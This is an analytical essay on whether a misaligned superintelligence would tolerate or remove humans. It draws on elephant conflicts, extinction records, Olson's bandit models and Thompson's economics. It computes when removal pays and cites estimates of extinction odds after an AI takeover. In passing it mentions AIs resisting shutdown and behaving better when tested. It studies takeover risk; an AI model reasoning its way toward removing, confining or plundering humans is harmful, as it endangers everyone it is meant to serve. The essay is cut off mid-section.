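# When powerful agents tolerate weaker agents that impose small costs on them

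## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Powerful parties often live beside weaker ones that burden them. States rule over unpopular minorities, and people share land with animals that eat their crops. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now ask how an AI far stronger than humanity would treat humans who got in its way. The powerful party can put up with the burden or get rid of whoever causes it.

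Some farmers in Sri Lanka have fields near wild elephants, which can destroy an entire crop in a single night, according to The Wildlife Society's *JWM*. Michigan Public's *Elephants eat their crops. Farmers strike back* (2026) reports that two failed crops are enough to ruin a farmer. The law forbids killing elephants, and the island's Buddhists and Hindus have long revered them, but some farmers kill them anyway. The number of elephants killed rose from 255 in 2011 to 488 in 2023, out of a population of about 7,400, while elephant attacks on farmers rose from 60 to 188. The toll may now be easing. Counterpoint's *Human-elephant conflict deaths decline in Sri Lanka* (2026) gives 207 elephants and 88 people dead by 21 August this year, which the wildlife department calls a notable decline, though it offered no figures for 2025. Still, most of the elephants roam free among 22 million people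 who could wipe them out. Sri Lankans as a whole tolerate the species, even though some farmers kill individual elephants that enter their fields.

Humans would be in the elephants' place if they lived alongside a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. They would occupy land it could build on and use energy it could run on. It would also have to spend attention on dealing with their requests and guarding against their attempts to switch it off. If it were misaligned, with goals that differed from what its makers intended, it might have no particular reason to want humans around. The question is whether it would leave them alone anyway.

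In both pairs, the stronger agent is the one that could remove the other if it chose to accept the effort and losses involved. Today's AI systems are not yet the stronger agent in this sense.

### What counts as tolerance

Wildlife researchers have argued for over a decade about what "tolerance" means. Bruskotter and Fulton (2012), in *Will hunters steward wolves?*, treated it as passive restraint up to some threshold number of animals. On this view, a hunter who leaves wolves alone tolerates them and need not do anything on their behalf. Treves disputed other parts of their comment but accepted that wolves may not need stewards if enough hunters do nothing.

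*A Wildlife Tolerance Model and Case Study for Understanding Human Wildlife Conflicts* (Kansky, Kidd and Knight, 2016) offers a second definition: tolerance is a person's ability and willingness to absorb the extra costs, potential or actual, of living with wildlife. A farmer may be willing to lose some of the harvest to elephants but unable to survive a second bad year. A superintelligence with a large share of the world's industry could easily absorb such losses, so its tolerance would depend almost entirely on its willingness. The paper also lists five things a survey can measure: how close people will let the animals come, how much damage they will accept, when they think killing is justified, how many animals they will live with, and how much effort they will put into prevention. Someone can score high on one and low on another. Similarly, an AI might tolerate a few million humans on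 a reserve but not eight billion spread over the planet.

One question is whether tolerance depends on how an agent feels or only on what it does. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Farm Households' Tolerance Toward Asian Elephants in China*, interviewed 873 farm households in Yunnan, the only part of China that still has wild elephants. Average tolerance was 2.40 on a scale where 1 is the least tolerant and 3 is neutral, and 66% of households reported low or very low tolerance of economic loss. Yet the herd, which numbers about 300, has recovered and spread under legal protection. The farmers' attitudes are intolerant, but in practice they and the state that restrains them are living with elephants. Bruskotter, Vucetich and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Synthetic Theory of Tolerance for Carnivores*, reviewed half a century of research on wolves and found that scholars used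 "tolerance" for attitudes, intentions and actions alike. They declined to choose one meaning.

Tolerance here means leaving a weaker agent in place and able to live its life although it imposes a cost that the stronger agent could end. Removal means ending that cost by killing, expelling, confining or dispossessing the weaker agent. Neither definition depends on motive, because what matters to the weaker agent is how the stronger one acts. A superintelligence that covered the world's farmland with solar panels without a thought for the farmers would still have removed them. Wildlife researchers, by contrast, generally keep the phrase "intolerant behaviors" for intentional harm, as Bruskotter and colleagues note.

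Tolerance is easy to confuse with indifference. Brenner and Metcalf (2019), in *Beyond the tolerance/intolerance dichotomy*, define tolerance as "accepting wildlife and/or wildlife behaviors that one dislikes", and put people with no strong feelings either way in a separate category. Nobody knows whether an AI would dislike anything, so the definition has to use cost instead of dislike, but the distinction still applies. An agent that leaves a valley alone because it has no use for it has shown no restraint, so its record there is poor evidence of what it will do when it wants the water. A survey of landowners that Brenner and Metcalf describe illustrates this. It asked about a beaver the landowners had merely seen, one that chewed trees and one that flooded a building, and respondents found drastic responses more acceptable as the damage got worse.

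Exploitation also differs from tolerance. A farmer keeps an ox alive, but it doesn't live its own life because the farmer controls what it does all day. Likewise, an AI that kept humans as a managed workforce would not be tolerating them. Care can lead to tolerance, but tolerance doesn't require it. A farmer who hates elephants but leaves them alive because he fears prison still tolerates them.

### When removal pays

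The choice depends on five quantities. The rule that combines them applies ordinary discounting and was written for this report, not taken from the studies above.

- c is the keeping cost, what the stronger agent loses each period by leaving the weaker one in place. It includes the best other use of whatever the weaker one occupies, so a forest full of elephants costs people the fields it could have been.
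- b is the benefit the stronger agent gets from the weaker one each period, such as labour, taxes or tourist income.
- v is intrinsic concern, the weight the stronger agent puts on the weaker one's life or wishes for their own sake, in the same units as c. Reverence for elephants belongs here.
- K is the removal cost, a one-off price that covers effort, resistance, risk and later punishment. A ban on killing elephants works by raising K.
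- δ (delta) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that says how much next period counts against this one. At δ = 0.95, losing 100 next year weighs as much as losing 95 now. A patient agent has a high δ.

Each period of tolerance costs the stronger agent c − b − v on balance. Over an endless run of periods that comes to (c − b − v)(1 + δ + δ² + …), which equals (c − b − v)/(1 − δ). Removal ends the whole stream for a single payment of K. It therefore pays when

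(c − b − v)/(1 − δ) > K.

Suppose c = 10, b = 4, v = 3 and δ = 0.95. The net cost is c − b − v = 3 per period, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ) = 60 over time. Removing the weaker agent is therefore better than tolerating it if removal costs 50, but worse if removal costs 80. The table gives the same comparison for other values.

| c | b | v | δ | Net cost over all periods | K | Cheaper course |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
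| 10 | 4 | 3 | 0.95 | 60 | 50 | removal |
| 10 | 4 | 3 | 0.95 | 60 | 80 | tolerance |
| 10 | 4 | 3 | 0.97 | 100 | 80 | removal |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 10 | 5 | removal |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.95 | −2 | 5 | tolerance |
| 10 | 9 | 3 | 0.95 | −40 | 5 | tolerance |

Whether removal is worthwhile depends on how c compares with K, so a small c alone doesn't settle the matter. People often reassure themselves that humans would cost a superintelligence next to nothing because they use so little of the Sun's output. They may well be right about c, but an agent powerful enough to keep humans at little cost may also be able to remove them at little cost. With c at 0.5 and K at 5, the stronger agent is still better off removing the weaker one. But when c is small, a small amount of concern can be decisive. In this example, raising v from 0 to 0.6 makes the stronger agent better off keeping the weaker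 one, whatever removal costs.

Patience can make a powerful agent less tolerant. When the weaker agent is a net cost, a more patient agent gives more weight to the future periods in which it would bear that cost. In the example with K = 80, tolerance is the better choice at δ = 0.95 but the worse choice at any δ above 0.9625.

When the weaker agent is a net benefit, a more patient stronger agent has more reason to tolerate it. This is clearest when the weaker agent has wealth to loot. Suppose it yields a net 2 per period, and removing it takes 40 in effort but brings in 100 of stored wealth, so that K is in effect −60. At δ = 0.95, the future benefits are worth only 40, so the stronger agent does better to remove the weaker one and gain 60. At δ = 0.98, they are worth 100, so it does better to tolerate the weaker agent.

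The rule identifies which option would benefit an agent more, but the agent won't always choose that option. An agent that treats killing as forbidden never makes the comparison. There may also be options between the two in the rule, such as building a fence that lowers c. K can change over time. If an AI grows more capable and K falls steadily from 80 to 50 over three years, the humans in the first example are safe only for the first two years, until K drops below 60, even though the AI's goals haven't changed.

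### The argument from precedent

One argument for optimism relies on past encounters instead of calculation. Unequal agents with conflicting aims have met countless times, within and between species, and most of those meetings ended in cooperation, avoidance or one side ignoring the other. On this view, more power doesn't obviously change the odds, because whatever makes an agent better at destroying also makes it better at trading and keeping out of the way. It is therefore sensible to expect coexistence unless someone can show why AI is different.

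Some evidence from human groups supports the premise. *Explaining Interethnic Cooperation* (Fearon and Laitin, 1996) points out that peaceful and even cooperative relations between ethnic groups are far more common than large-scale violence, contrary to the impression given by journalists and scholars of conflict. The paper attributes this to formal and informal institutions that contain quarrels between individuals. The finding may therefore not extend to an AI and humanity, which might share no such institutions.

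The claim about power is only partly right. Greater capability lowers K, but it can also lower c by making the weaker agent easier to work around. If it halves both the net cost and K, the decision stays the same. But these changes won't necessarily cancel out, and greater capability may also lower b, since a stronger agent can learn to make for itself what it used to get from the weaker one.

A worse problem with the premise is that groups that were wiped out tend to go uncounted. *Undiscovered bird extinctions obscure the true magnitude of human-driven extinction waves* (Cooke, Sayol and colleagues, 2023) estimates how many bird extinctions have been missed. It models how many fossil extinctions turn up on 69 archipelagos given the research effort there, then estimates how many would turn up if every archipelago were as well studied as New Zealand. It concludes that about 1,430 bird species,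 roughly one in nine, have been lost since the Late Pleistocene (a span of some 126,000 years), nearly all with some human contribution. About 55% of the lost species have left no record that anyone has found. The estimate assumes no undiscovered losses on continents, so the true figure is probably higher.

Timing makes the bias worse. On many islands, extinctions came soon after people arrived and then slowed because the vulnerable species were already gone. A visitor a few centuries later would have seen people living among the surviving birds and might have concluded that people had done birds little harm.

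The elephants in the Sri Lankan fields belong to one of the few species of very large plant-eaters that survived the late-Quaternary extinctions. In *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues (2024) find that only 11 of 57 plant-eating species weighing a tonne or more survived. Their list includes three living elephant species and twelve extinct relatives, including mammoths and mastodons. They conclude that humans were the key driver and that climate had little effect, though they acknowledge that the topic remains controversial. Counting surviving species also understates the losses, because the Asian elephant survives but has lost nearly all its former range in China.

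None of this shows that extermination is the normal outcome. Eight in nine bird species survive after the correction. But the share lost ranges from about 11% for birds to about 80% for very large herbivores, and the argument from precedent gives no way to choose between them. The large herbivores are probably the closer match to humans, because humans use a lot of land and energy, but that is a judgement call.

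Pessimists also rely on a biased sample. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay from January 2026, cites the colonisation of Aboriginal Australia, the conquests of the Aztecs and Incas and the Scramble for Africa, and argues that a superintelligence would have a far larger advantage over humans than Cortés had over the Aztecs. These cases show that removal and subjugation happen, sometimes at the hands of a few hundred men. But we can't use them to estimate how often, because the essay set out to find precedents for catastrophe. It is more useful to ask of each case, good or bad, what burden the weaker side imposed, what it supplied and what removing it would have required.

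### How the evidence differs from the AI case

Human conflicts with wildlife have the right sort of power gap, but they differ from the AI case in other ways. Humans could try to negotiate with an AI, sign a contract or offer to pay for the damage they cause, and elephants can do none of these. A government can also protect elephants on behalf of city dwellers who lose nothing, while farmers bear the losses. A single dominant AI would bear the losses from its own decision. Finally, v in the wildlife case comes from human religion and feeling, for which an AI may have no counterpart.

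Relations between majorities and minorities involve bargaining, law and trade, so they provide much richer evidence on b. But the gap in ability between the two groups is tiny. A ruler who expels a community of skilled traders can't manufacture replacements, and the people expelled can fight back or take their skills to a rival. An AI might be able to copy the skills and might have no rival. Majorities and minorities also share a human psychology, which can make tolerance easier or harder.

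Economic models of rulers and subjects can represent a power gap of any size. They show which quantity determines the decision under stated assumptions, but they need values for c and K, and for a superintelligence those values are guesses.

Experiments on current AI systems at least study the right kind of agent. But these systems usually have no real power over the weaker party, and the costs are only described in a prompt. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test, and its successors may be trained quite differently.

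## Estimating what it would cost an AI to leave humans alone

By leaving humans alone, a superintelligence could lose sunlight, land, fuel, time, security and somewhere to dump its heat. Losses that recur for as long as humans stay belong in the keeping cost, c. Losses that arise only once, or only if the AI tries to get rid of people, change the removal cost, K. Most published estimates are rough, and several come from blog posts and their comments, but they are good enough to show which losses could be large.

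### Sunlight

An AI that wanted as much energy as possible could surround the Sun with a Dyson swarm, a fleet of orbiting solar collectors. Earth would go dark and freeze unless the AI left a gap in the swarm. Eliezer Yudkowsky estimates how much sunlight the AI would give up by leaving one in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024). Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and expects superintelligence to kill everyone if anyone builds it soon. Earth catches about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, and Yudkowsky argues that Arnault won't send you $77 just because he can afford to.

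The share of the Sun's light that hits Earth depends on Earth's radius, R, and its distance from the Sun, d. Earth blocks a disc of area πR², and at that distance the sunlight has spread over a sphere of area 4πd², so Earth's share is (R/d)²/4. Since R/d is about 4.3 × 10⁻⁵, the share is about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

This is the light Earth receives at any one moment. Collectors nearer the Sun orbit faster than Earth, so they would keep drifting into the gap. The simplest fix is to leave an empty band around the whole sphere, as wide as Earth looks from the Sun. The band's area is 2R × 2πd, which is a fraction R/d of the sphere's area, or about 4 × 10⁻⁵. That is roughly 94,000 times the first figure, because the band keeps Earth's whole yearly path clear, while Earth occupies only one point on it at a time. The same fraction of Arnault's fortune is about $7 million.

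Even this estimate is too low for a swarm close to the Sun, because it treats the Sun as a point. The Sun is 109 times as wide as Earth, and every part of its face sends light to Earth. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, the light headed for Earth passes through a circle about 860,000 km across. An empty band that wide would take up about 0.7% of the swarm, though a second layer of collectors beyond Earth's orbit could catch most of the light that passed through the band and missed Earth.

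The AI could instead steer each collector aside whenever it was about to block Earth's light. That would take engines and constant upkeep, but a swarm needs upkeep anyway. According to Centauri Dreams' *Megastructures* (2025), which describes a paper by astronomer Brian Lacki, collectors can start to collide once their guidance systems fail. Steering them out of Earth's light might therefore take only modest extra resources.

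Heat could be a much bigger problem than shade. Solar panels give off infrared, and panels beyond Earth's orbit would send some of it back towards Earth. Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable* reports that a complete swarm beyond Earth's orbit would warm Earth by 140 °C. The study behind that number, Peters's *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* (2025), also describes a partial swarm at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun. It would yield 4% of the Sun's power and warm Earth by less than 3 °C. According to pv magazine, this swarm would cover 22% of the sphere. An AI that stopped there for Earth's sake would give up nearly four-fifths of what a complete swarm could collect.

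How much of that loss the AI could avoid depends on how well it could aim the heat away from Earth. Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares mention this problem in *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think it can probably be solved, but that doing so would take effort.

Lost sunlight is a keeping cost, since the AI would bear it every period. It is zero until the AI builds in space on a large scale. It then grows with the AI's swarm of solar collectors, but becomes a smaller share of the AI's income once the AI reaches other stars.

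### Land, fuel and heat on Earth

A Dyson swarm may take a long time to build. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* questions the common claim that Dyson swarms would follow within a few years of automating AI research. Until a swarm existed, the AI's main base would be Earth, which it would share with eight billion people.

Leaving people the land they live on and farm is a keeping cost, equal to what the AI could have earned by building there. This cost would be small at first because the AI could use deserts, then grow as empty land filled up, and finally shrink as industry left the planet. Some computing may leave early. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* reports that several technology companies already plan to run AI data centres in orbit, where sunlight is stronger and more constant. The AI might still build on Earth's land, though, because technology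 that made it cheap to build in orbit would probably make it cheap to build on farmland too, and the AI could do both.

*But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023) points out that living things are also fuel. Soares, quoting from memory, says that burning a square metre of living matter yields about ten times the energy that a square metre receives from sunlight in a day. Figures in AlterNet's *Earth's battery running low* (2015) suggest he is about right. The article estimates that living matter held 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon in Roman times, storing 35 zettajoules (35 × 10²¹ joules) of energy, and that the carbon has since fallen to 550 billion tonnes. If the energy fell in proportion, about 19 zettajoules remain. Spread over the land, where most living matter is, that equals eight or nine days of the sunlight that reaches the ground.

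An AI can burn a forest only once, so this fuel works like loot rather than a keeping cost, lowering K by its value minus the effort of collecting it. The fuel could be worth having for an AI confined to Earth, since 19 zettajoules would cover humanity's present energy use for more than 30 years. It would be worth almost nothing to an AI with a complete swarm, because the Sun gives off that much energy every 50 microseconds.

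Waste heat is probably the tightest limit on an AI that shares the planet. Nearly all the power it used would end up as heat, and Earth sheds extra heat only by getting warmer. A planet's temperature rises with the fourth root of the heat it has to shed. If the AI added 1% to the heat Earth gets from the Sun, Earth's average temperature of 288 kelvin would therefore rise by about a quarter of 1%, or 0.7 °C. That 1% is about 1.7 × 10¹⁵ watts, roughly a hundred times humanity's current power use. An economy that doubled its power use every year from today's level would reach that amount in under seven years. Three years later, the warming would be between 5 and 6 °C.

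To keep Earth habitable, the AI would have to stop expanding there well before it ran out of sunlight or land, because its waste heat would make the planet too hot. The growth it gave up would be a keeping cost, which would rise quickly for as long as the AI could not expand elsewhere. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that keeps expanding and boils the oceans to cool its computers. The cost would fall once most industry was in space, where the AI could keep adding surface to radiate heat.

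### Delay

These limits would slow the AI down, and even a patient AI has some reason to hurry, because the universe is expanding and more distant galaxies are moving permanently out of reach. Paul Christiano, who pioneered the training of AI on human feedback, made a rough estimate of the loss in a reply to Soares. He guessed that keeping Earth livable would delay the AI by closer to a month than a year, and that killing humans would gain it between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources.

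Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives similar figures in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He thinks that moving people into shelters would probably delay the AI by less than a month. In the discussion under the notes, he adds that sparing Earth itself would probably take less than a year and should take less than three. He estimates that the AI would give up around a billionth of its long-run resources or less.

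People in shelters would be alive, but the AI would have taken their homes and confined them, so it would have removed them rather than tolerated them. Yudkowsky's figure of 800 gigawatts, or 100 watts per person, also covers only keeping everyone's body running. That is 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the Sun's output, and about 200,000 times less than the light Earth receives. Greenblatt also considers an AI that scans people's brains and runs them as software, which would take perhaps a trillionth of its resources. The lowest estimates in this debate are for survival alone, and an AI that cared only slightly about humans might choose whichever form of survival used the fewest resources.

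The AI would pay for the delay only once, near the start. If D is the cost of the delay, removal pays when

D + (c − b − v)/(1 − δ) > K.

D would be much larger for an impatient AI. Postponing all future income by one month multiplies its value by the monthly discount factor δ, so the AI loses a share 1 − δ of that value. If δ is 0.99, the loss is 1%, ten million times Greenblatt's figure of one billionth. Greater patience therefore makes the recurring cost of humans weigh more and the initial delay weigh less.

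Competition can also make D large. An AI that slowed down alone for a few days in the middle of a war could lose most of its share to the others, even though all of them would lose almost nothing if they slowed down together. Christiano thinks this kind of conflict is the most likely reason humanity would die out after an AI takeover. Soares doubts that AIs would fight over resources for long, because he expects a single AI to gain a decisive lead quickly.

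### The danger humans pose

Soares also gives a reason, unrelated to resources, why an AI might kill people. Humans who had just built one superintelligence might build another, which could be a serious rival. He argues that killing everyone would be easier than monitoring them closely enough to prevent this, especially as they would be trying to evade the monitoring.

Guarding people is part of the cost of keeping them around. The researcher Carl Shulman, who broadly agrees with Christiano, replied that this cost would be small, because several superintelligent guards per person would not need much energy compared with the person's own body. If so, guarding all of humanity would take something like another 800 gigawatts. That would be trivial for an AI with a large industry in space, though perhaps not for one still working from a few data centres.

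Human strength protects people by raising K, because they could do more harm if the AI attacked them, but it also endangers them by raising c, because they could do more harm if it left them alone. Nuclear missiles raise both K and c, so it's not obvious that humans would be safer with more of them.

Both effects should fade as the AI's lead grows. Christiano thinks even a moderately advanced civilisation could cut its risk of serious trouble from humans to well under one in a billion, using well under a trillionth of its resources. He worries more about weak AIs, which might carry out threats to make people back down, or might have no way to be safe except by killing people. The most dangerous time would then be early on, when an AI could win a fight with humanity but couldn't yet safely leave people alone.

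### Greenblatt's estimates of deaths

Greenblatt's notes turn these considerations into probabilities. All of them assume that misaligned AIs have already seized effectively all power.

| Cause of death | Chance that a large share of people die | Average share of people killed | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion destroys what people need to live | 25% | 30% | 15% |
| Killing people helps the AI take or hold power | not given | 25% | 5% |
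| The AI wants people dead, or changed beyond recognition | 8% | not given | 4% |

The figures for killing to take or hold power apply only if expansion has not already caused extinction. Across these causes, Greenblatt estimates about a 25% chance of extinction and expects about half of all people to die, averaged over the possible outcomes. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, so the exact numbers are unreliable.

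Greenblatt thinks expansion contributes most to the risk of extinction, even though an AI would give up very little by sparing people from it. He gives an 85% chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep humans alive, either because it cares a little or because some other civilisation would pay it to. He also gives a 20% chance that a small motive isn't enough, because the AI might be impatient, be locked in a race or never get round to sparing them. This leaves about a 70% chance that a small motive exists and is enough. Small motives do little to reduce the risk from the other two causes. An AI that could improve its odds of winning by killing people would hold back only if it cared about them a great deal.

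Greenblatt later raised his estimate of the chance that expansion kills more than half of humanity to about 35%, and put the chance of something like extinction at about 25%. One reader who accepted the general argument still put the chance of the AI caring even a little, for any reason, at no more than 10–15%. The dispute is mostly about what the AI would want, so better estimates of sunlight or delay wouldn't settle it. Greenblatt also counts people in shelters as survivors, so on his own figures tolerance must be less likely than survival.

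### Does cheap mean safe, or costly mean doomed?

The rule does not include the AI's total resources, although optimists often argue that an AI with a whole Solar System to use would not need Earth. Yudkowsky uses the Arnault comparison to make the narrow point that being able to afford $77 explains very little about who gets it.

The comparison is weaker as a prediction about billionaires. A reader of Yudkowsky's post noted that Arnault has given around $100 million to charity, enough for 1.3 million gifts of $77. Yudkowsky had partly anticipated this. Even if Arnault gave away his whole fortune in $77 gifts, he could make fewer than three billion of them, and there are far more possible causes than that. An AI could likewise be generous and still give nothing to humans. Another reader objected that humans would only be asking to keep what they already have, which sounds easier to grant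 than a gift. It would be easier for an AI that saw a difference between taking and not giving, but not for one that cared only about the final result.

A small amount of intrinsic concern could still be enough, depending on how it worked. If an AI would spend a billionth of whatever it owned on leaving humans alone, that amount would grow with its wealth and would cover Greenblatt's estimate. But suppose it valued humanity about as much as one spare star system. If sparing Earth meant giving up one galaxy out of a billion, it would keep the galaxy, which contains around a hundred billion stars.

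A reader raised this objection in a comment on Greenblatt's notes, and Greenblatt replied that he meant the first sort of concern. He pointed out that humans have it too, since few people would kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. The human example shows that such concern can exist, but not that training would produce it in an AI. Christiano does think some slight kindness is quite likely.

Pessimists can also conclude too quickly that an AI would remove humans because sparing them uses resources. That conclusion requires, among other things, that the AI want more than it can get while sparing them. An AI that wanted only a few gigawatts of power would lose nothing by leaving the rest of the sunlight alone. Yudkowsky replies that developers would see such an AI as a failure and build a more ambitious one, and that a lazy AI might build a tireless successor to do its work. This is a good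 reason to expect at least one ambitious AI, which would be enough to endanger humans unless other AIs stopped it.

The other missing step is K, the cost of removing humans, which has to be less than what removal saves. Elephants get some protection because killing them takes work. Humans might get much less, because many of the deaths in these scenarios would be side effects. An AI that built a swarm around the Sun with no gap to let light reach Earth would freeze the planet without doing anything extra, so K would consist only of the cost of overcoming whatever resistance people could put up. Sparing them would take extra work. Yudkowsky and Soares observe in *If Anyone Builds It* that hardly anyone spares the sugar to keep the nearest anthill well fed. Hardly anyone sets out to destroy it either, but a builder who wants the site will pave over it without checking for ants.

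## Checking whether the weaker agent's output makes it worth keeping

A builder who would pave over an anthill might move a beehive, because bees make honey. In the rule for when removal is worthwhile, the honey is part of b, the benefit the stronger agent gets from the weaker one each period. Economists have long studied how much such a benefit restrains a ruler nobody can punish, and one of them has applied their models to a superintelligence.

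### Why a bandit might settle down

The economist Mancur Olson got his theory of government from reading about Chinese warlords of the 1920s, who taxed people heavily and kept much of the money (Olson, 1993, *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*). Yet most people in the territory of one warlord, Feng Yu-hsiang, apparently preferred him to White Wolf, a roving bandit whose army he defeated. White Wolf robbed a place and moved on, so he had no reason to leave anything behind. Feng was a stationary bandit who robbed the same people year after year, and he could collect more if they had a reason to plant crops and build. He therefore gained by taking only part of their income and keeping other robbers out.

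Olson calls this stake in other people's output an encompassing interest. McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, turned the idea into a formal model, which Azfar and McGuire (2001), in *The Natural Economic Advantage of Dictatorship over Democracy*, restate. The ruler picks a tax rate t and an amount G to spend on things like roads and courts, so as to maximise

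tY(G, t) − G,

where Y is total output, which rises with G and falls with t. At the best choice,

Y + tYₜ = 0 and tY_G = 1,

where Yₜ and Y_G are the changes in output from slightly more tax and slightly more spending. Suppose people produce 100 when untaxed and 1 less for each percentage point of tax. A 30% tax then raises 21, a 50% tax raises 25 and a 70% tax raises 21 again, so the ruler stops at 50%. Since he gets half of any extra output, he spends on roads until the last unit of spending adds only 2 to output.

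The ruler's subjects are better off than under White Wolf, but he still takes as much as he profitably can. They may also lose their own institutions. Azfar and McGuire show that a democratic local government under such a ruler would choose to raise no taxes and provide nothing, because any further tax would do its citizens more harm than good. Human governments might shrink in the same way under an AI that taxed humanity, even if it never attacked them.

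The restraint lasts only while the ruler expects to stay. A ruler who cares only about getting through the next year gains by seizing anything worth more than a year's tax on it. Olson calls the examples of kings and dictators who did this almost beyond counting. Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) raises a separate doubt about whether rulers like Stalin and Mao behaved anything like profit-maximisers. Both held power for decades and presided over millions of deaths among the people they taxed, so even a secure ruler can have aims that matter more to him than revenue.

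### Three ways an AI might hold back

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2025) asks how an AI with no concern for humans would treat them. He imagines an AI that wants to make paperclips and needs zinc, which humans own. He first gives humans a fairly strong position, then weakens it step by step.

At the start, humans can still punish the AI with fines or by cutting off its electricity. The AI will trade for zinc instead of stealing it only if it expects humans to carry out the punishment and being caught and punished would be worse than paying. Suppose a theft costs humans 10 and shutting down the AI's data centres costs them 50. They will let the theft go, and the AI can predict this. Thompson compares this to societies that tolerate some crime because stopping all of it would cost too much. But an AI could take a great deal through thefts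 that were each too small to punish. Humans might prevent this by building a reputation for punishing even small thefts, but Thompson's game has only one round, so it can't model reputation.

Next, Thompson considers an AI that is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals that control other regions. If it takes everything, people move to a rival for good, so it may prefer to take little enough that they stay. This protects people only if the rival takes less and they can bring their livelihoods with them, which is easier for a programmer than for the owner of a zinc mine. The rival also has to want them. If keeping people uses more resources than they produce, AIs would compete to turn them away.

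Thompson then traps humans under a single AI. It can strip them of everything this year, which brings in S, but they will have less reason to produce afterwards and it will get only s in each later year. Or it can tax them, which brings in T every year. With the discount factor δ, taxing forever is worth T/(1 − δ), and stripping is worth S now plus δs/(1 − δ) later. Taxing is at least as good when

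T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives T ≥ S − δ(S − s), or

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

If S = 100, T = 30 and s = 10, the condition becomes 90δ ≥ 70, so the AI taxes people if δ is at least 0.78. At δ = 0.95, taxing is worth 600 and stripping is worth 290. At δ = 0.5, taxing is worth 60 and stripping is worth 110. An AI with rivals can use the same condition to decide whether to skim, with s now low because people have left.

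The threshold depends only on the ratios between S, T and s. If all three were a thousand times smaller, it would still be 0.78, so an AI could prefer taxing to stripping even if human output were a tiny part of its income. This assumes that collecting the tax costs nothing.

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because a digital mind with backups has no natural lifespan. But Olson's rulers turned to plunder when they thought they might lose power, and an AI could think the same. If its δ were 0.99 but it had a 25% chance each year of losing control of humanity to a rival, its effective δ would be 0.99 × 0.75, or about 0.74, which is below the threshold.

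Good investments could have the same effect. If the AI could earn more than about 29% a year, it would end up richer by seizing people's wealth now and investing it, unless human output was growing too. An AI economy that doubled every year would offer far more than 29%. Thompson's AI is therefore most likely to plunder during rapid growth, when its hold on power may also be least secure.

Thompson also warns against a safety proposal from some researchers to build AIs that care only about the near future, since these would have less reason to seek power or resist being switched off. If such an AI became powerful anyway, it would have little reason to leave people anything, so a takeover would be worse for them. The proposal could still be worthwhile if it made a takeover much less likely.

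Thompson suggests that an AI might even limit its own power by committing to a fixed tax schedule, so that people would invest more. On Olson's account, people would have little reason to believe such a promise, because no court can hold an absolute ruler to it. Olson knows of no long, unbroken line of absolute rulers who respected their subjects' property.

### Trading on credit

In Thompson's last case, the AI gets only one chance to take from humans, perhaps because many AIs have insecure claims on the same zinc, so it has no future tax to protect. Humans can still defend themselves by producing just enough to live on, which leaves little worth stealing, and offering to make more if the AI pays in advance.

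Let E be what the AI gains from the trade, I what it gains by ignoring humans and using its time elsewhere, and β the discount for waiting until the zinc is ready. It pays in advance when βE ≥ I, or

β ≥ I/E.

If trading with humans is worth 50 to the AI and ignoring them is worth 40, β must be at least 0.8 for the AI to trade. Below that, the AI ignores humans and leaves them only enough to live on.

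Thompson takes this idea from *Trading with Bandits* (Leeson, 2007), which drew on the reports of about 20 European travellers to west central Africa in the late nineteenth century. Caravans, typically of 70 or 80 people, came inland for ivory, beeswax and wild rubber. They controlled the supply of guns and could leave before anyone caught them, so they could often have robbed the villages they visited. Instead they commonly paid in advance and waited months or years for the goods. The villagers left the rubber in the forest until they owed it to someone, so a raider would find very little. A caravan that was owed ivory also had a reason to keep its debtors alive and to deter other caravans from attacking them.

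Leaving goods uncollected in the forest worked poorly as a trick where a village's wealth was in people and livestock, which couldn't be left there. Leeson finds that mentions of credit were rare when slaves dominated the trade and became common once ivory, rubber and wax replaced them. That fits his theory, but most of his sources date from the later period, so the rarity of earlier mentions is weak evidence.

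An AI that wanted human labour could seize the workers themselves, as slave traders did. Thompson accepts that it might enslave people and argues that it would feed and even educate them if that raised their output. This would be exploitation rather than tolerance, however. Olson notes that hunter-gatherers had little reason to keep slaves, because captives produced less than guarding them required. A superintelligence might not have that problem if guarding people takes as few resources as Carl Shulman expects.

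The form of payment also affects whether the stronger agent can take it back. The caravans paid in cloth, alcohol and tobacco, which people used up quickly, so the traders couldn't come back and reclaim them. An AI that paid in medical treatment couldn't take it back either, but one that paid in land or machines could.

Thompson's payoffs suggest that humans are better off in this case than when a single AI taxes them, although he says the opposite. Humans who sell on credit get as much as they would from ordinary trade, while taxed humans get nothing in return for what they hand over. The payoffs differ because Thompson gives the taxed humans no choices, not even to produce less. If people can withhold their output from an AI that has one chance to take it, they can presumably withhold it from one that plans to stay.

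### When the land is worth more than the people

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires that humans can't punish the AI, that they can't leave, and that the AI is impatient. But he compares only two options, taxing people and taking everything they have, and both leave people where they are. The AI could also remove them and use the space for something else, the option that models of mass killing focus on.

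Suppose the powerful agent takes S in the first year, incurs the removal cost K, and earns c a year from the second year on from whatever replaces people. Removal is then worth S − K + δc/(1 − δ). The table uses the same S, T and s as before and shows the value of removal before subtracting K.

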